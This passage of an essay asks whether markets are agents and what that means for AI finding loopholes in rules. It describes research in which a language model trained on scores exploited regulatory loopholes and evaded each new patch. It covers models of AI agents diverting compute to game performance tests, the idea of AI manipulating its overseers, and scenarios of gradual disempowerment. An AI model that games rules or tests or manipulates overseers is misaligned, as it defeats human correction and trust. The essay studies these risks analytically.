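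Now suppose that the patrols stay as they were, but the harbour authority raises every boat's mooring fee by 20 cents for each boat that smuggles. A single owner pays the increase on all 100 boats, so each smuggling boat costs the fleet another $20, and the owner again cuts the number from 40 to 30. A separate owner who smuggles pays only 20 cents more, and the other owners pay the remaining $19.80, so about 80 boats still smuggle. The harbour's actions now affect its income in a new way, but the harbour as a whole has not adapted. The agents in this experiment are the 100 owners, each watching one boat's earnings.

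The result could depend on which variables the experimenter records. Kenton and colleagues accept that their method identifies decisions and goals only relative to a choice of variables, and that a coarser description may change which agents it finds. A researcher who recorded only the number of boats and the profit per trip would see one respond to the other, and might identify a single decision-maker.

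An example from Kenton and colleagues gives this idea some support. In a common design for AI systems, one component, the actor, picks whatever action a second component, the critic, rates highest. The critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. A detailed model of the system contains two agents, neither of which has reward as its goal, while a coarser model contains one agent that pursues reward. They regard both models as accurate, so a system can have an aim that its parts lack. But engineers combined the components so that following accurate predictions would lead to reward. The harbour's separate owners don't maximise its total income, and nobody arranged the harbour so that they would.

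When smugglers change routes because of patrols, each one adapts, and the market's adaptation is just the result of theirs. But the mix of routes can also shift when no smuggler switches. Patrols at sea can raise the share of smugglers who use land routes just by removing more of those who go by sea, and patrols on land would raise the sea share in the same way. If anything adapts in this case, it is the market, since no individual smuggler does.

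Under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. By the same reasoning, a population of smugglers together with the process that removes some of them might count as an agent. The causal definition therefore applies most easily to the market when its members act with the least thought.

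This would be an odd agent, though. The mix of smugglers shifts towards whatever survives, and if only those who gave up smuggling for fishing survived, it would shift towards fishing just as readily. Unlike the thermostat's designers, who want a warm room, the cull has no preference about whether the trade continues. The proof that the method finds the right agents also doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that agents always respond in the best possible way, and a cull can take many seasons to get close to that.

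### Four tests that a river passes

In the February 2026 post *Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, the software engineer Gunnar Zarncke starts from how regularly markets circumvent rules, which makes the circumvention look purposeful. Zarncke argues that we shouldn't require a market to have explicit goals before calling it an agent, because we attribute agency to animals when they avoid things, adapt and persist. The post proposes four tests that an outside observer could apply: whether the system persists and adapts, whether its past affects its future in ways that no single participant accounts for, whether different interventions provoke different and structured responses, and whether it recovers from disruption.

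The smuggling market passes all four, but so does a river.

| Test | Smuggling market | River |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The trade continues on new routes | The river keeps flowing as its bed shifts |
| Memory | Contacts and known methods outlast arrests | Old floods cut the channel that new water follows |
| Structured response | Patrols raise pilots' fees, while arrests of leaders produce smaller groups | A dam creates a lake, while embankments speed up the current |
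| Recovery | Supplies return after a big organisation falls | The flow returns after a drought |

The two Supreme Court justices who compared money with water could accept every line of this table, so passing Zarncke's tests does not show that a market is more like a smuggler than a river. Zarncke does not claim that it does, and gives no confident answer about whether the market is an agent. The post uses the invisible hand as a borderline case for testing theories of agency, and suggests that a theory that too quickly counts the market as an agent is probably too loose.

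A reader replied that market behaviour is not a separate thing but one way of adding up interactions between many individuals, who are similar enough for the sum to be somewhat predictable. This is right about the harbour, where the number of smuggling boats is a count of owners' choices. But the same argument would apply to a firm, which also consists of individuals, and the three partners' firm can hold a view that two of them reject. The reply therefore needs a premise about how the individuals combine. The firm has a procedure that turns their opinions into one decision that binds them all, whereas people in a market are connected only because each person's decision changes the conditions the others face.

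Zarncke had already run into the problem of a loose definition two months earlier. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* describes a program that looks for agents in raw data without being told beforehand what they are. It assumes that an agent has a boundary. Once we know what crosses the boundary in both directions, we should learn nothing more about the outside world from the agent's inner state. The program groups related variables and checks whether each group has such a boundary, allowing for some leakage. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer, larger groups.

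When the simulated agents shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program soon merged them into one. It also classed separate solar panels as a single agent if they all responded to sunlight in the same way. It would probably also merge carriers who watch the same price and compete for the same buyers. Zarncke thinks overlooking an agent is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there, which is a reason to tolerate some false alarms. But a program that merges whatever interacts will find an agent in every market, including those where no one is evading anything.

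### Processes that outlast their participants

Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes are another attempt to describe what persists when participants change. One example is a group that keeps walking to a restaurant no matter who is in front. Critch adds in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that persuading the whole group not to go can be easier than persuading one person.

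That remark shows a difference between the walk and the smuggling market. The walkers have a consensus, however fragile, which someone can try to change by suggesting another restaurant. They may even form a small group agent. The smugglers have no common decision to reconsider, so a government can't persuade them as a group and has to change what each smuggler stands to gain.

Critch avoids calling these processes agents because the word would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to use the word anyway, Critch offers an informal definition with two conditions. The boundary between the process and its surroundings must cut across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and the process must tend to keep going if someone interferes with one of those agents.

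The smuggling market meets both of Critch's conditions. It includes a pilot's night flights but not his marriage or his tourist business, and it survives his arrest. A queue outside a bakery also meets them, since it takes up only part of each customer's day and continues if one of them leaves. A cartel that would collapse without its founder fails the second condition, although it may fully satisfy List and Pettit's criteria. Critch's definition measures how replaceable the participants are, and a group can have replaceable participants without having any aims.

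*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) considers how a collection of limited AI systems might together become as capable as a person across all tasks. The systems could form group agents, as people form corporations, with beliefs and motives distinct from those of the members. They could also interact as people do in financial markets, where everyone acts on their own information and incentives, and prices combine the results. Tomašev and colleagues expect that a market could also develop abilities beyond those of any participant, but they don't describe it as having beliefs or motives.

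The same distinction helps with smuggling. The market can find a route that most carriers had never heard of and reward the stranger who knew it. The whole system has this ability, even if it has no desire for the goods to arrive.

### What each definition costs

If the definition of an agent is broad enough to include rivers and bakery queues, the market easily counts as one, but we learn almost nothing by calling it that. A government still wouldn't know whether a threat could deter the market or whether the market would keep a promise. The label could also mislead a government into expecting the market to send 40 boats and wondering who sent the other 40.

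The intentional stance avoids some of this because it has to produce predictions. But it is a loose test as long as we can choose the market's goal after seeing what the market did. It is a better test if we fix the goal in advance, and the harbour then fails it.

Kenton and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem. It implies that most AI systems trained by trial and error stop being agents when training ends, because what they have learned no longer adapts to changes in how their actions affect the world. But a fixed program could still steer a boat past patrols for years, and the coastguard would have good reason to care about it whether the agency belonged to the program or only to the training that produced it.

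An investigator who applies List and Pettit's conditions could overlook a group that is only beginning to form. Carriers might start by warning each other about patrols, then share the cost of a lost boat, and only later make decisions together. Until they make decisions together, they have no procedure that could give the group a belief.

An investigator could detect such a change in the harbour without settling on a definition. Suppose four firms own 25 boats each. If each firm considers only its own profit, they send 64 boats in total, and the mooring fee reduces this to 60. If they have a pact to maximise their joint profit, they send 40, and the fee reduces this to 30. An investigator who knew the earnings could therefore tell whether the firms had a pact by counting boats, even if they had never put it in writing.

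## What the market case shows about search without an agent

Smugglers find a new route after a ban, although the market they trade in is not an agent. It is tempting to conclude that searching for a way round an obstacle needs no agent at all. If so, someone who warns about AI would not have to show that an AI system wants anything. The argument has four steps:

1. Markets find nearest unblocked strategies.
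2. Markets are not agents.
3. So finding nearest unblocked strategies does not require an agent.
4. So an AI system could find them without having desires.

### Where the argument breaks

Step 1 is true often enough, but not always, since car thieves and Somali pirates mostly failed to find a substitute. Step 2 is true on any definition of an agent strict enough to exclude rivers. Step 3 is ambiguous, because it could mean that whatever finds the substitute need not itself be an agent, or that no agent need take part. Markets support only the first, weaker claim, because their participants are agents even though the market itself is not.

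Step 4 depends on the stronger claim. A market has no mind of its own, but it can draw on the minds of participants such as landlords and lawyers. A language model contains no such participants, so if it got round a rule without having desires, no other part of the system would supply them.

On the aggregated-intention account, markets show that a search can succeed without a planner, but they don't support the stronger claim that it can succeed without minds. They leave that question open because, in every market we have observed, people were looking for the new routes and contracts.

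On the selection-based account, the stronger claim follows, because the mix of traders changes even if nobody looks for anything. But it follows only for searches that, like this one, already have some variety, remove the failures, and reach each new method by a small change to one that already works. In Yudkowsky's story about an AI that wants people to be happy, the move from heroin to cocaine meets these conditions, because it swaps one ingredient and works immediately. The later move to an advertising campaign does not meet them, because half a campaign persuades nobody, so selection would not keep it until the rest appeared.

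Most real markets combine the two processes. In the example of the smugglers and the sea patrols, selection accounted for only about a quarter of the move to land routes. Such a market is evidence of mindless search only for the part of the change that selection explains.

### What Yudkowsky infers from people

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital avoids this mistake. He cites evasion of the law under a heading about behaviour "sometimes observed in humans", and concludes that his theory applies to at least some "pseudo-economic agents (humans)". The prefix "pseudo-" seems to concede that people are not the perfect calculators of economic theory, but he is still reasoning from people who search on purpose to AI systems that he assumes do the same. Evidence that KPMG's staff knew what they were doing therefore supports him, and counts only against someone who offers markets as an example of the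 "other search" that his definition also allows.

His chess example is a better candidate. He imagines an early program that tries to win but plays badly, and for some strange reason keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If the programmers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. The move doesn't help the program win. The program finds a similar move because the programmers blocked the first one without removing its cause.

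In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of the reasoning but disagreed about its importance. He read it as an argument against building AI to pursue an explicit goal written down by its designers. He thought a system that maximises something, minus an ad hoc penalty for the bad solutions people have noticed, looked "totally doomed", so anyone was unlikely to build one. He suspected that AI researchers who dismiss the problem often do so for the same reason.

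To locate the disagreement, Yudkowsky asked whether advanced AI systems will be consequentialists "or take the maximum of anything over a rich space", and thought they would. He expected Christiano to answer that approval agents, which do what a human overseer would approve of, are different. Yudkowsky bet that they too would turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the design. He promised to add to the page that the problem arises from "consequentialism and/or bounded maximizing" in a rich domain where nobody can specify the right values exactly.

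Neither of them was discussing markets, but the "and/or" matters for step 4 because a program can maximise without wanting anything. When Dell closed a Mexican town in her model of drug routes, her program returned the next shortest road to the border. This proves step 4 more quickly than any market does, but it works only because Dell gave the program a complete road map, and the program could never have returned a route by boat.

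### The 2011 debate about markets

Members of the forum LessWrong use the term "optimisation process" for evolution, human intelligence and anything else that reliably produces results that would hardly ever arise by chance. In January 2011 Konkvistador asked, in *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, whether markets count as a separate example. One could object that a market only organises the intelligence of the people in it.

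Konkvistador suggested that a process counts as separate only if it can work without using another one. Evolution passes this test because it needs no intelligence. Konkvistador was moderately confident that an idealised market would also pass, because its selfish, rational traders might not need anything like human intelligence.

In a reply, one commenter rejected the test because we wouldn't call something a market unless it had "agentlike components", meaning participants who at least roughly try to satisfy their preferences within a budget. They still counted markets as optimisation processes. Economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, self-interested traders reach a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The commenter called those assumptions "ludicrously unrealistic" for human markets, but thought the result showed that market forces do something that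 "isn't a simple property of any of the market's component agents".

The reply is probably right that the test is a poor definition of optimisation, but the test is a good way to judge evidence for step 3. To learn whether a search can work without minds, we need a process that works when its parts have none. An efficient result that belongs to no trader doesn't show how much the traders had to think. Gode and Sunder's random programs had the agent-like features the reply requires, but in a very minimal form, since each only compared an offer with a number. So "agent-like" parts need not have minds, at least when all they do is name prices.

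A calculation can also replace the traders. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) cites the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich, who showed that one form of central optimisation of industry is essentially equivalent to a free market of agents pursuing profit. Thousands of profit-seekers or a single computation could produce the same production plan, so we cannot tell from the plan alone whether any agents were involved. But such a computation, like Dell's, starts from a list of the available methods.

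Others in the thread argued about whether water flowing downhill is an optimisation process. Timtyler said it is, because it maximises entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. An opponent answered that it lacks "retargetability". If the environment changes, natural selection pushes a population in a new direction by the same mechanism, and a rational agent with new tastes chooses new actions, but it is hard to see how to give water a different "downhill". The opponent would accept iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, because somebody could move the magnets. Timtyler replied that somebody could shape the ground too, and that the usual definition of optimisation did not include retargetability.

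Whether or not it works as a definition, retargetability separates markets from rivers better than persistence or recovery does. If buyers lose interest in cocaine and want untaxed cigarettes, the same boats can carry cigarettes. But the table with magnets is just as retargetable as the market, so retargetability doesn't show that a mind is involved either.

### Companies made of people who know better

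The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that technology billionaires who fear superintelligent AI are really describing their own companies. The AI they imagine pursues one goal and ignores everything else, as does a company that pursues only market share. According to a passage quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), Chiang wanted companies to "wake up", in the sense of recognising the consequences of their behaviour.

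Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepted the resemblance but not what he took Chiang to infer from it, that fears about AI are absurd. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he pointed out, and nobody concludes that fusion power plants will never exist. (A commenter, komponisto, thought this missed the point, because Chiang was arguing about capitalism and not about AI.)

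Alexander calls both companies and future AI systems "non-human optimizers". In his account, Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because it consists entirely of people who know that, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. He expects a superintelligent AI to similarly know what humans value without being motivated by it.

This example supports the weaker reading of step 3, since a company can pursue something that few of its staff would choose for its own sake. It doesn't support the stronger reading, because an engineer who adds a feature to keep users on the site presumably does so deliberately, even if the motive is to get promoted. The company is indifferent because of what it pays people to do, but it relies on their skill to pursue its goal.

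Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* states that companies can plan across many domains, model human psychology and deceive people "in virtue of being composed of humans". How far they outperform one person depends on the task. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go only slightly better than its best player, because combining many mediocre players doesn't produce a great one. But Boeing can design a far better aircraft than any of its engineers could alone, because they can divide the work.

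The search for loopholes seems easy to divide among many people. KPMG invited its whole staff to submit ideas and needed only a few to succeed. A market divides the search even further. Although each idea can still come from a single person, this division helps explain why a market can produce routes that most traffickers would have missed.

The people in a company also limit what it will do. Even the people in a tobacco company would refuse to be turned into paperclips, as in the standard example of an AI with a senseless goal. An executive may turn down a profitable scheme for fear of prison, since the company would keep most of the profit and the executive would serve the sentence. So people make a company better at finding ways around rules but less likely to use all of them. An AI system might be able to find them too, without people's reluctance to use them.

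### Better examples than markets

Biological evolution is better evidence than markets that search can do without an agent. Bacteria that become resistant to a drug don't intend to evade it, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Evolution has also produced eyes and wings, so the results of such a search can be very complex.

But evolution needs a lot to get that far. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* ends with a list of requirements that includes accurate copying, a lasting link between features and reproduction, and frequent births that replace much of the population. Yudkowsky thought that even if companies copied themselves perfectly, they would be at most ten generations into the process.

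Training an AI system may meet these requirements better than a market does. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) asks whether natural selection will apply to AI development, using a shorter list by the biologist Richard Lewontin. His conditions are usually given as variation, inheritance and differences in success. Within a single training run, a model produces varied answers, a scoring rule favours some of them, and a computer stores the adjusted model exactly. A thousand rounds that each halved the possibilities could in principle supply a thousand bits, the scale of design Yudkowsky credits to human inventors in companies. Training usually adjusts one model instead of culling a population, but it also selects behaviour by its results.

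There is direct evidence that training of this kind finds loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated settings with rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that lawmakers later closed. The researchers removed the amendments that closed them and trained a language model to propose plans that would score well. They told it the rules and how they would score the outcome, but did not ask it to look for loopholes.

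Plans that broke the rules scored zero, while permitted plans scored between 0.5 and 2, depending on how they ranked against others in the same batch and whether they beat the best result so far. Training then made the higher-scoring plans more likely. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch to close it, added the patch to the rules and started another round. New patches redirected the search towards subtler loopholes, and the process did not stabilise.

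Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that produced the same number of plans without retraining the model.

| Method | Known loopholes found | Plans that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| One large batch, no patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated requests with a growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Mutating and recombining candidates | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Training on the scores | 61.25% | 90.85% |

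Training did best, but the model had found more than half of the known loopholes before this training. It had already learnt from an enormous amount of human writing, which probably described some of them. Liu and colleagues partly addressed that worry with 40 invented settings, where training again produced the largest share of plans that matched none of the planted loopholes. Still, the language model seems to have supplied complex plans ready-made, as people do in Yudkowsky's companies, and selection by score added less.

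That also explains why training need not be limited to small steps. Natural selection can't preserve half an advertising campaign, but a language model can write a whole one in a single attempt, and training then only has to make the model more likely to do so again.

So the system could find a loophole without anyone wanting one or telling it to evade anything. It is less clear whether the search was mindless, because the model read every rule and patch before it wrote a plan. Training has no foresight, but the model it produces might, just as evolution had no foresight but produced people who do. Step 4 could therefore be true of the training but false of the trained model. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) observes that although today's AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

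### Learning what a patch is for

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI system might learn the purpose behind a patch instead of looking for the next gap. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners tell it not to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid breaking blue vases, then red ones, then black ones with enamel. A better robot would identify what the prohibitions have in common and stop breaking vases. Armstrong hoped that a system given enough varied patches, such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings", could infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

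Armstrong left open whether this would work, or whether the system would learn to manipulate the people instructing it. One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the simplest pattern can be the wrong one, because if people reward a system by pressing a button, "make them press the button" is simpler than anything they value. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

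The thread also mentions a real program that behaved like the careless robot. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko devised strategies for a naval wargame, and several times, when a rule change blocked one strategy, it found a similar one.

The market case is a warning for Armstrong's proposal because understanding a rule's purpose doesn't make anyone adopt it. Landlords in Barcelona can tell what a rent cap is for without a series of patches, and the tax advisers whom McBarnet interviewed understood the law's purpose well enough to design around it. Alexander's Facebook example suggests the same. An AI system would therefore have to both infer the purpose and treat it as binding. Its designers have one advantage over legislators because they can try to change the system's aims, whereas legislators can change what a landlord gains from a lease but not what the landlord cares about.

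Selection is less likely to serve a rule's purpose. When a patrol catches smugglers at sea, those who escape learn nothing from it about why the government objects to cocaine. A process that responds only to which variants fail can't distinguish a rule's purpose from its enforcement, so it will stop causing a harm only if every way of causing it is punished.

### Economies that need fewer people

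So far every market has depended on people, which makes it hard to tell how much their intentions contribute. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what might happen as that dependence weakens. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. They argue that the economy serves people fairly well partly because people choose what to buy and where to work, but mainly because it can't run without them. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it by doing useful work of their own.

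If AI systems do most of the work, wages stop connecting production to what people want. People could still get richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and human spending doubles from 70 to 140. People can buy twice as much, but their share of demand falls from 70% to 14%, so firms have more reason to serve other customers. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

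The drift doesn't require a plot by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues write that it could happen even while each system successfully follows its instructions. Companies adopt AI because it is cheaper, and states adopt it because rival states do. These intentions add up to a result nobody planned. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect selection, with decision-makers who resist the pressure to adopt AI losing out to those who don't. Their scenario has no planner, but it isn't mindless, since managers and governments understand what they are adopting.

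Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a market in which AI agents do have aims. A firm gives its agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent diverts some of it, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. It chooses b to maximise

m × profit from the remaining capacity (A − b) + the score from the unauthorised task

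Here m is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep after allowing for an economy-wide loss. This loss becomes more likely as the agents together divert more capacity. If the loss would destroy half of all output, m is 0.95 when its probability is 10% and 0.8 when its probability is 40%. As m falls, honest work pays an agent less while the score pays the same, so the agent has reason to divert more.

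Prices have the opposite effect. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers to complement that work, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more. The economy can have one stable outcome or several, including one with little diversion and one with a lot, depending on which force is stronger. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion. However, answers from AI models are weak evidence about a real economy.

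No agent in this model aims at the common loss, just as no smuggler aims to keep the whole country supplied. Each takes the risk as given and pursues its own objective. Pinter contrasts this approach with models by Ely and Szentes and by Chassang, in which selection acts on the objectives themselves. Economists modelling AI face much the same choice between intention and selection as people who study smuggling. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports a similar result from simulated marketplaces, where AI sellers undercut one another in destructive price spirals. Showing them more of their competitors' prices could make the spirals worse.

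Fewer people would also mean fewer refusals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes companies' and countries' need for people as a brake on economic activity that is useless or harmful to them. The KPMG reviewer who disliked BLIPS eventually withdrew his objections, but he delayed it for months. A firm that could replace him with software might not have had to wait. Kulveit and colleagues add that where the economy already rewards harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

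Some critics think this underrates how people would respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. In Catalonia, parliament did respond, closing the gap in the rent cap within two years. But the tenants were also voters, and the government needed their taxes, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken.

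*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* holds that even a fully automated economy should serve people by providing what their purchases show they want. Human wishes would then still determine what the search aims for, whether profit-seeking agents or a central program carried it out. This arrangement also requires people to have money to spend after they stop earning wages, which would depend on who owns the machines and what governments redistribute.
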